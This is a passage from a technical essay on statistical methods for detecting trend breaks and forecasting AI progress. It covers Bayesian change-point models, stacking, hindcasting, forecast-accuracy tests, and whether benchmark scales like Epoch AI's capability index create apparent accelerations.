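A Bayesian change-point model treats the break date as an unknown. The analyst spreads prior probability over the possible dates, multiplies each probability by how well a break at that date explains the data, and rescales the results to add up to one. *Detection of trend changes in time series using Bayesian inference* (2011) models a change in both the trend and the size of the fluctuations around it at the unknown date, and the resulting distribution gives the most probable date with bounds. *Interactive Change Point Detection using optimisation approach and Bayesian statistics* (2021) extends this to several dates at once.

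To compute such a distribution for the invented series, we give every quarterly date from year one to year five the same prior probability, then weight each by the likelihood of its best-fitting pair of separate lines, which is proportional to S^(−n/2). The most probable date is two and a quarter years, which the sup-F search also picked, but it gets only 20% of the probability. The dates from year two to year four together get 92%.

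Probabilities spread over possible break dates convey the uncertainty better than a single date, but this series has no break at all. The probabilities add up to one because the model assumes a break somewhere. To test whether there was one, the analyst has to include candidate curves without a break, at least one of which should accelerate smoothly.

Averaging over dates also makes the trend look like smooth acceleration, even if every candidate contains a break. Each pair of lines changes slope at a single date, but the average of the pairs bends gradually between years two and four.

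### Stacking

Stacking chooses weights by how well the combination predicts. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits every curve to the rest, and records the probability density that each curve gave to the missing value. After doing this for all n observations, the analyst looks for the weights, none negative and adding up to one, that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where y₋ᵢ means all the data except observation i. The result is a recipe for a mixture. A stacking weight of 0.6 doesn't mean that a curve has a 60% chance of being true.

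Yao and colleagues recommend stacking when every candidate model is wrong. Given enough data, Bayesian model averaging puts all its weight on the single closest candidate, however poor it is. In one of their simulations, the data came from a normal distribution centred on 3.4, while the eight candidates were centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, Bayesian averaging settled on the candidate centred on 3. Stacking kept a mixture, which predicted new data better except in extremely small samples.

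In a forum comment, Korenblit applied stacking to METR's time-horizon data, comparing a straight line with a trend that breaks in early 2024. The trend with the break got 64% of the weight, and its slope was more than seven times as steep after the break as before. But the two fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

AI series are short for this method. Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores estimate predictive accuracy poorly when there are fewer than five observations per parameter. Two joined lines have five parameters, counting the break date and the error variance, so they need data on about 25 AI models. Leaving out one observation is also a poor test of forecasting, because a model from the middle of the series has neighbours on both sides. A curve can predict that model well and still be badly wrong three years past the end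 of the data.

### The list of candidates

Akaike weights and posterior probabilities are shares of a fixed total, so they depend on which curves the analyst includes. Removing the quadratic from the invented example raises the AIC-based probability of a break from 18% to over 99.9%, although the data haven't changed. Burnham and Anderson point out that the ratio between two curves' weights doesn't depend on the other candidates. In the example, the joined lines have about 12,000 times the Akaike weight of the single line, with or without the quadratic. Reporting these ratios lets readers add a curve of their own.

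Averaging over several growth curves gives zero probability to any curve left out. None of the eight curves that Epoch AI fitted to its capability measures levels off, so no average over them could forecast a plateau. Adding an S-curve, as Ge and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem. An S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential in early data, so someone would still have to choose its weight.

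Near-duplicate curves cause the opposite problem. Five of Epoch AI's eight curves accelerate smoothly, two allow a break or a split between kinds of model, and one is a straight line. Giving all eight the same prior would put 62.5% on smooth acceleration merely because there are more formulas for it. Epoch AI avoided this by keeping a set of near-best curves instead of averaging. When Yao and colleagues added copies of one candidate to their simulation, Bayesian averaging gave that candidate increasing weight and predicted worse, while stacking was unaffected.

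One remedy is a "dilution" prior, which gives less weight to candidates that resemble each other. For growth curves, an analyst could split the prior equally among constant growth, breaks and smooth acceleration, then divide each third among the formulas of that kind.

Yao and colleagues would ideally avoid averaging altogether and build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. For a bend in a trend, such a model could be

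y = a + bt + d·w·ln(1 + e^((t − T)/w))

Growth rises from b to b + d around date T, and w sets how long the change takes. As w shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches two straight lines that meet at T. If w is large, growth climbs slowly over the whole period. Instead of choosing between a break and a smooth curve, we can estimate w to find how quickly growth changed, which is closer to what people want to know. With only a few dozen noisy points, though, the estimate of w will often stay close to its prior.

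### Forecasts that rest on judgement

Bayes' rule makes the odds between two curves equal to their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. When both curves explain the past equally well, that ratio is one and the odds do not change. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis that fitted four curves, makes the same point: "Your priors rule here."

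Much can then depend on judgement, as a prominent AI forecast shows. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which supports the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that matches the company's best engineer at every coding task while being much faster and cheaper. One of its two methods extends METR's time horizon along three possible curves. In the first, growth is exponential. In the second, it is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and in the third, each doubling takes 10% longer. Lifland gave these curves probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, while Jurkovic chose 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

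They had two reasons for taking superexponential growth seriously. Horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, based on few data points, compared with every 7 months since 2019. The step from one-month to two-month tasks also seems smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks.

Lifland's central estimates were a starting horizon of 15 minutes, a required horizon of ten working years and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Going from the starting horizon to the required one takes about 16 doublings. Without the forecast's other adjustments, these take 73 months on the exponential curve, 37 on the superexponential curve and 168 on the slowing curve, so the choice of curve changes the waiting time by a factor of more than four.

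In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton called it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. A member of the forecasting team replied that they mostly agreed about the historical data, which barely distinguished superexponential from exponential growth. The team's weight on superexponential growth came from a conceptual argument that skills which carry over to longer tasks should make each further doubling easier. Cutting Lifland's weight from 0.45 to 0.05 and giving the difference to exponential growth would lengthen the average wait in the simplified calculation by about 15 months, so the two sides could disagree by that much even if both accepted all of METR's measurements.

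In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable because there was so little evidence to extrapolate from. Writing the weights down at least lets a critic change them and see the effect.

Averaging over curves does not protect against mistakes that all the curves share. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model to make superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which made the median date from the time-horizon method 5 months later. A better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which affected every curve, delayed it by 13 months. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that all the corrections together moved the date from August 2027 to November 2029.

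## What can predictions of unseen data show?

An analyst can also judge a curve by how well it predicts data not used to fit it. In the simplest version, a holdout test, the analyst sets aside the end of a series, fits each curve to the rest, and compares the forecasts with the data set aside. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from the next four years fell inside the forecast range. But a range can pass such a test just by being wide, so its width matters too.

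Holding data back lets us distinguish curves that look alike in the training period. If we fit a two-piece line to the first four years of the invented curve, y = t + 0.1t², with no measurement error, the best fit stays within 0.07 doublings of the curve over those years. By year six, the curve reaches 9.6 doublings, while the two-piece line reaches 8.7 and a single straight line fitted to the same four years reaches 8.1.

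### Expanding-window validation

A single holdout gives one verdict, which may depend on where the analyst cut the series. Expanding-window validation repeats the test from many starting points:

1. Choose a minimum training window. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, suggest at least two to three observations per unknown parameter. Two joined lines with an unknown break date have four parameters, so they need 8 to 12.
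2. Fit every curve to that window, including any break date.
3. Forecast a fixed distance ahead, called the horizon, and record the error.
4. Add the next observation, refit everything and forecast again, until the data run out.
5. Average the errors for each curve, keeping different horizons apart.

Technology forecasters call this hindcasting, because the analyst makes the forecast as if from a past date. With y in doublings, an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two, however large the values are. The root mean squared error measures the typical size of the errors. The average signed error is also worth reporting, since a curve that always forecasts too low probably has the wrong shape.

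With a minimum window of 12 points, the 24 noisy points of the invented series allow nine forecasts one year ahead. The straight line forecasts too low all nine times, with a root mean squared error of 0.74 doublings, compared with 0.34 for the quadratic. A pair of lines would forecast too low by 0.25 to 0.4 doublings even without measurement error, and the bend between them would again move later as the window grew, from year 1.5 to year 2.5.

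A model with the correct shape doesn't always forecast best. The invented series is curved, but with 11 or fewer training points and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, a straight line forecasts it better on average than a quadratic at every horizon. With so few points, the estimate of the curvature is so imprecise that including it makes forecasts worse. *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (2009) bases a test on this idea, checking whether an effect is both real and estimated precisely enough to improve forecasts.

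### Is one curve really better than another?

Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test checks whether a difference in forecast accuracy is larger than chance would produce. For each forecast, the analyst subtracts one curve's squared error from the other's, giving a series of differences d. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

where d̄ is the average difference, n the number of forecasts and V the variance of the differences, adjusted for correlation between them. In large samples, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

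The adjustment matters because forecasts several steps ahead overlap. A surprise in early 2025 affects the error of every forecast made before it for a later date. For the nine forecasts of the invented series, d̄ is 0.43 in favour of the quadratic. Treating the forecasts as independent gives a statistic of 3.1. Allowing for correlation between forecasts up to three quarters apart lowers it to 2.3, and a common small-sample correction then lowers it to 1.4. The cutoff for nine forecasts is 2.3, so the test does not establish that the true curve forecasts better than the wrong one.

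*Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that when forecasts are made several steps ahead, the estimate of V is often negative in small samples. The calculation then fails because it requires the square root of V.

The same 24 points gave very strong evidence of curvature when we used all of them at once, with the squared term 6.1 standard errors from zero. Most of that evidence disappears when the analyst uses half the sample for training and judges the curves on nine overlapping forecasts. Many economists distrust a result that holds within the sample but not outside it. However, Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that the two kinds of test are equally reliable when there is no real effect, provided that each uses proper cutoffs. They attribute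 the more frequent positive results of in-sample tests to greater power. In the 2005 published version, they also reject data mining and unmodelled breaks as plausible explanations. When the series is short, a curve's failure to predict unseen data better is therefore only weak evidence against it.

The tests also measure slightly different things. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) presents a test for comparing models that may have the wrong functional form. The test counts errors from estimating a model on limited data as part of that model's performance, so a simple line can fairly come out ahead without correctly describing the trend.

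### When a good forecast stops working

*Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2005) presents a test that needs only one curve. The paper defines a forecast breakdown as a model performing significantly worse on new data than on the data used to fit it. For each forecast, the analyst computes a "surprise loss", which is the squared forecast error minus the average squared error in the training window. The test indicates a breakdown if the average surprise loss is more than about 1.64 standard errors above zero. The training window can stay fixed, roll forward or expand.

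A straight line fitted to the first 16 points of the invented series has an average squared error of 0.054 on those points and 0.80 on the next eight. This is a fifteenfold increase, although nothing happened at year four. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2022), a review of the field, states that a model's forecasting performance can change without a break in its parameters, and that a break does not always change its performance.

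Noisier data can also cause a breakdown, and the test can't distinguish this from a changed trend. The average surprise loss should be above zero even when neither the trend nor the noise has changed, because fitting a curve to past data makes its errors there look too small. In an ordinary regression with 16 training points and four parameters, squared errors on new data should exceed those in the training window by about half the error variance, and by more when a trend is extrapolated.

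Giacomini and Rossi offer a correction for this, but their corrected fixed-window test still gave too many false alarms when the training window had 50 observations. Their theory also excludes random walks, so an analyst who suspects one would have to test the changes between observations instead.

### Evidence from other technologies

The best evidence on how well growth curves predict comes from outside AI. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They compared six laws:

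| Law | What drives costs down |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time, at a constant exponential rate |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons. The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long ones, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to its extra parameter. Nordhaus's law fitted past data well, so the fit alone gave no reason to reject it, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the main comparison.

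Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws. For all the laws, the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 with each additional year of forecast horizon, so the error itself grew faster at longer horizons.

Wright's and Moore's laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially, and in that case the two laws make the same prediction. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that their forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. Distinguishing the laws by hindcasting would require data on technologies whose production suddenly sped up or slowed down.

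Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on how large the forecast errors should be. Starting from 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling and treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. If K is the estimated spread of the yearly changes, the expected squared error is

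K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the last bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate of change, a mistake that grows with every year of extrapolation. The factor in front allows for having to estimate K. In multiples of K, the typical error is:

| Years ahead | From 5 past changes | From 15 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
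| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.4 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years, each made from five past changes. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. Each year's change tended to resemble the previous year's, and adding this correlation to the formula brought the predicted errors into line with the observed ones.

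The correlation makes a large difference to a single forecast. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. Using 33 past changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a probability of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the correlation, the same calculation gives about 1%.

Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear trend breaks, which they did not model separately. The breaks increased the forecast errors, so forecast ranges that match those errors already allow for breaks as frequent and as large as the ones in the 53 histories. Ranges calculated from how closely a curve fits its own training data do not allow for such breaks, and Farmer and Lafond note that several studies have found these ranges too narrow.

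Even a well-tested method can err in one direction. When Farmer and Lafond forecast more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which costs fell faster than both the experts and the extrapolations had predicted.

### One acceleration is one test

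Hindcasts of AI progress can look better supported than they are. A series of 15 models with a minimum training window of 8 yields 28 forecasts across all horizons, but only seven outcomes to compare them with, so many forecasts share an outcome. Farmer and Lafond dealt with the same overlap by generating artificial histories for every technology and repeating the entire hindcast on each set. They used the results to judge how much the average error could vary by chance.

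Simulation can't supply more real accelerations, however. If progress sped up once, in 2024, every straight line fitted to earlier data will forecast too low afterwards, and a dozen such failures all reflect the same event. They show that the old line stopped working, but are little help in judging whether AI trends generally bend suddenly or gradually, or whether a curve that forecast well through this acceleration would do so through the next. Farmer and Lafond could pool 53 technologies with largely separate histories. Training compute, cost and benchmark scores largely describe the same AI models, so they provide much less independent evidence.

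Analysts also choose which curves to test after seeing the data. Expanding-window validation estimates each curve's parameters without using later observations, but the analyst had already seen those observations when choosing the curve. For example, Epoch AI published its comparison of eight curves in 2026, when the 2024 speed-up was already well known. The strictest test uses only data that arrive after the curve is published. Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the earlier data closely but failed this test within months.

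Later information can also enter a hindcast through the measurements. Because Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and benchmark difficulties in the ECI together, new results can change the scores of old models. A hindcast from 2023 that uses today's scores therefore uses information nobody had in 2023. To avoid this, the analyst needs the index as it stood on each forecast date.

### Recent data or all of it

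A forecaster who suspects that growth has recently changed can use only the data since the break, which avoids mixing in the old growth rate but leaves few observations. Using the whole series gives a steadier estimate, but of a rate that may no longer apply. Pesaran and Timmermann showed that including some data from before the break can reduce the expected squared error, especially if the break is small or recent.

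Take a capability measure that gained an average of 0.4 doublings a quarter for 16 quarters, with individual quarters varying around the average by a standard deviation of 0.2. Growth may then have sped up, and the forecaster has four more quarters of data. For a random walk whose drift changes, Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derive the expected squared error one step ahead. In multiples of the variance of the quarterly changes, it is

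1 + [λ(W − 4)/W]² + 1/W

where W is the number of recent quarters used, at least four here, and λ is the increase in growth divided by 0.2. The 1 is the next quarter's unavoidable noise, the middle term is the bias from old data, and 1/W is the noise in the estimated growth rate.

| Quarters used | No speed-up | 25% speed-up | 50% speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Last 8 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.38 |
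| All 20 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.69 |

When the speed-up is below about 28%, the full series gives better forecasts than the last four quarters alone, even though most of its data come from before the speed-up. With a 25% speed-up, using the last eight quarters works best, four from before the speed-up and four from after. The ranking is the same at longer horizons, but the differences in error are larger. Two years ahead, after a 50% speed-up, the typical error is 1.4 doublings with all the data and 1.0 with the last four quarters.

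In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the size or date of the break. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, the estimated break date averaged observation 62. When breaks were small, averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths worked better than estimating a date. Pesaran and Pick found that such averaging is better than using the full series for all but the smallest breaks.

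The technology data give some reason not to discard old observations too quickly. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the training window from 4 yearly changes to 16, forecasts improved at roughly the rate expected if each technology's underlying pace had stayed constant.

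## Can the scale or the choice of data points create a break?

Break tests, averaging and forecasts all take the series as given. But an analyst can write the same test score on more than one scale, and a series that is straight on one may bend on another. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering a question correctly, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by exactly 1 each year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
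|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Accuracies of 50%, 73% and 88% are equally spaced in log-odds, but in percentage points the gap shrinks from 23 to 15. This can create an apparent break when accuracy rises by one of these log-odds steps each year and reaches 50% in year 3. An analyst working in percentage points would see yearly gains triple from 7 points to 23 with data from only years 0 to 3, but shrink from 23 points to 7 with data from only years 3 to 6.

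Any series that always rises becomes a straight line on some scale. For example, the invented curve y = t + 0.1t² accelerates, but converting each score y to √(25 + 10y) − 5 gives a line that rises by exactly 1 a year and keeps the models in the same order. A claim that capability has accelerated therefore needs a reason for its choice of scale.

A sharp bend is harder to remove by changing the scale. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Only a scale with its own sharp bend at the same level can straighten the line. But with noisy data, analysts have to average each slope over a year or more, and a smooth change of scale can change the ratio of those averages.

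Compute and money have natural scales because their units add up. Two training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP use as much computation as one run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the same holds for dollars once we adjust for inflation. Benchmark scores don't add up this way, so combining two models that score 40% doesn't produce one that scores 80%. The people who write a benchmark choose its questions, and that choice determines how much a given gain in capability raises the score. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty detect small differences in a narrow range of capability, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wide range less precisely.

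*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher, it has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required.

### An earlier dispute about sudden jumps

AI researchers argued about scales before they argued about trend breaks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of metric might create the apparent jumps in ability.

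*Brain in a Vat* (2023) reduces their argument to a metric of the form xⁿ, where x is the chance of getting one step right and n is the number of steps. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time completes the whole task 3%, 11% or 35% of the time, so steady gains per step look like a sudden jump in the completion rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the sharp jumps in accuracy correspond to smooth curves in underlying measures, such as the probability of each token (a word or part of a word).

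Later work found that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored partly trained models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using the probability each model gave the correct answer and a measure of squared prediction error. On both metrics, as with plain accuracy, performance rose sharply only after the model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns it.

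### How item response theory sets the units

Capability indices get their scale from item response theory, which, according to *Basic concepts of item response theory* (2020), many large testing programmes use to construct and score exams. The theory gives each test-taker an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a (its sharpness). If p is the probability of a correct answer,

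ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

This is the ECI formula rearranged, with C for θ, D for b and the slope α for a. The ECI treats each benchmark as a single question and its score as p.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Suppose a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1. The model's capability is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. A later model that scores 73% on the new benchmark is 1 unit above its difficulty, and so must be 4 units above the old one's, even if nobody tested it on the old benchmark. These links matter because most scores are missing. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

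A ratio of ECI slopes depends on the index's S-shaped logistic curve, which treats equal steps in log-odds as equal steps in capability. The index's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect the ratio. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which treats equal steps in percentage points as equal within a benchmark. The two versions fitted almost equally well (R² was 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the straight line), so we can't tell from the data which spacing is right.

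The discriminations matter even more. A rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit if a benchmark's discrimination is 1, and half a unit if it is 2. If the estimated discriminations are too low for newer benchmarks relative to older ones, steady progress will seem to speed up.

The formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding hard coding benchmarks to the index would therefore favour models that are strong at coding.

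Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. But many people found the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though Ho and colleagues estimate that the later jump was almost twice as large. Ho and colleagues suggest that this may be because there were many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or because the scores of the oldest models are unreliable.

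Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a November switch to a Bayesian model that gives the ECI better-justified uncertainty estimates. However, these estimates can't show whether the ECI's units are evenly spaced.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

The 2026 essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no existing scale can show how fast AI capability is growing. It separates two inferences, one from a score to the skill the test measures and one from that skill to what people care about. These connections can be loose if the goal is only to rank models, but they must be nearly exact to compare the sizes of the gaps between models.

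On this view, better statistics can repair only the first connection. If all benchmarks had the same discrimination, one unit of capability would always add the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer. But the scale would still measure success at answering benchmark questions, and equal steps on it need not be equal steps in mathematical or programming ability. If each benchmark could instead have its own rising curve of any shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

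The time horizon has a natural unit, hours, but the author doubts that capability is proportional to hours. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to hours, that single update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Taking logarithms avoids this conclusion, but then the logarithm determines the spacing between models.

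The essay also claims that one measurement artefact could affect both the ECI and the time horizon, in which case their 2024 accelerations would not be independent evidence. Very short software tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter of METR's test suite. Most of the others are longer and require many steps to go right, so small gains per step produce large gains in success, as in the ten-step example. The measured trend would therefore steepen once steadily improving models had mastered the short tasks, and it does steepen at about that point. A revision of the suite, such as METR's version 1.1, could move or soften this bend. The same explanation would account for the odd result that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon falls by about 25% if every short task it failed is counted as a pass.

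A similar problem could arise in the ECI from the mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks that arrived with reasoning models in 2024. The author found that benchmarks released since then discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. Sharper tests of what new models do best could make steady progress look faster.

The ECI is better protected against this problem than the time horizon. It estimates a separate discrimination for each benchmark, so it should count a given rise in score as a smaller gain on a benchmark that discriminates more sharply. The scale could create an artefact only if those estimates were wrong, possibly because a penalty in the fit pulls them all towards zero. Without the penalty, the author found that newer benchmarks discriminate up to twice as sharply as older ones. If that figure is right, and only newer benchmarks determine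 the later slope, a slope ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.4 (1.9 × 1.5/2). The true effect should be smaller, because many models released after April 2024 were also tested on older benchmarks, and the author thinks the penalty is probably too mild to matter much.

The author also concedes that the evidence is far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may in fact distinguish more sharply between models, in which case the ECI adjusts for this correctly. Older benchmarks may also seem to distinguish poorly because most of the models tested on them score near the maximum.

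### How to check for a distorted scale

A reader commenting on the essay proposed refitting the ECI with curves other than the logistic to see whether the speed-up remains. The reader also suggested scoring each model only on benchmarks older than itself, or letting a benchmark's discrimination differ between models released before and after it. The author expected the speed-up to survive other curves and to shrink only slightly if models were scored only on older benchmarks. The author thought it would be strong evidence of an artefact if the speed-up vanished, but that its survival would prove little because all the benchmarks would still share one shape of curve.

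The author suggested a simulation to address that gap. An analyst would start from steady progress, give the benchmarks differently shaped S-curves, and see how much distortion it takes to produce the observed bend. If a slight distortion is enough, the bend is weak evidence of a speed-up. If it takes distortions much larger than any visible in real scores, the speed-up is probably real.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts growth on the ECI at about 8 points a year before April 2024, when the record score was about 128, and 15 points a year afterwards. If real growth was constant and the scale alone created this break, a point above 128 would have to represent only about 53% as much capability as a point below it.

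Weaker models can help us distinguish this kind of distortion from a real speed-up, because they reach the same level of capability later. A distortion would make them appear to speed up when they reach that level, rather than on the date when the leading models appeared to. Google's mid-sized Gemma models passed 128 between June 2024 and March 2025. In Epoch AI's data, they gained 12 points a year over that period and 11 a year from then until April 2026. A scale that stretched above 128 should have made them appear to speed up, unless their real progress slowed at the same time. Three imprecise scores from one family are weak evidence, but an analyst could repeat the check with many more.

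The author also suggested using only benchmarks that span the suspected date, so that a switch to new tests can't cause the bend. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) does something similar when building its own capability index, first fitting the scale to ten benchmarks that link older and newer models and still separate recent ones. The drawback is that fewer scores determine the scale.

Another reader defended the measures by noting that the ECI and the time horizon correlate strongly. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ECI accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This is good evidence that both rank models sensibly, but they would also correlate if both scales were distorted in the same way.

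### Which models and benchmarks enter the series

Even on a perfect scale, the choice of models can change the result. From Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, we can compare the record at the end of each June with the median score of all the listed models released in the first half of that year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 126.2 | 130.0 | 147.5 | 162.5 |
| Median model | 98.2 | 119.8 | 139.6 | 149.4 |

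The record's yearly gain rose from 4 points to 18 and then fell to 15. The median's fell from 22 to 20 and then to 10. The record therefore sped up in 2024, while the median slowed down throughout.

The median score partly reflects which models Epoch AI chose to test. Many of the early 2023 models are small and open, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says coverage of smaller models is spottier because frontier models take priority. If the share of small models falls, the median rises faster than the technology improves. The record score avoids this problem, but it depends on very few models.

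Other features of the data push the slope ratio in predictable directions:

| Feature of the data | Effect on the slope ratio |
|---|---|
| A score that is too high at the start of the series | Raises it by flattening the early slope |
| A score that is too high just before the break | Lowers it by steepening the early slope and flattening the later one |
| A score that is too high at the end | Raises it by steepening the later slope |
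| Weak early models missing | Raises it by flattening the early slope |
| More frequent releases after the break | Raises it |
| Saturated benchmarks that nobody replaces | Lowers it |
| More training towards the benchmarks after the break | Raises it |

One early score can greatly change the measured rate of progress. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and held the record for almost a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the record rose by only 1.3 points a year. But the 90% interval for GPT-4's score extends down to 120.8, and starting from that score, the rise would have been 6.4 points a year.

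Older models would help estimate the early slope, but few have enough scores. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the slope ratio fell from 1.95 to about 1.7. Epoch AI has since extended the ECI back to December 2021, but warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

Including unreleased models can raise the latest scores in a series. The website Globaia reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

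More frequent releases can raise the record even if the technology improves no faster, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Suppose each score has an independent error of about 1.5 points. The highest of ten equally good models will then score about 0.8 points more, on average, than the highest of four. That is small compared with 15 points a year, but it could matter over a few months. Frequent releases also give recent years more weight in a fitted line. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, partly to guard against this, and its main conclusions held in all four.

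Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. An index that kept only old tests would therefore show a slowdown as scores approached 100%. New tests can instead make the end of the series too steep. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. The first models to do well may then be rated too highly.

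To test whether companies train models towards benchmarks, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks for which AI companies had published their own results with ten for which they hadn't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with an average p-value of 0.22. However, the test compares levels of capability, so it can't show whether companies trained towards benchmarks more heavily after 2024.

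The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because a computer can check the answers automatically. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI says recent training has not focused on this setting. According to the essay, WeirdML is also a single test with relatively low discrimination, so a shared artefact would not be expected to affect it. The WeirdML result therefore fits both a real acceleration and an artefact. A real acceleration could also have gone unnoticed because there is only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models.

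## Has the growth of training compute changed pace?

Training compute began to grow much faster around 2010, and no later change of pace is nearly as well established. Researchers have also reported a separate trend of very large models from 2015, a slowdown around 2018 and another since 2024. Each claim depends heavily on which models the researchers counted.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

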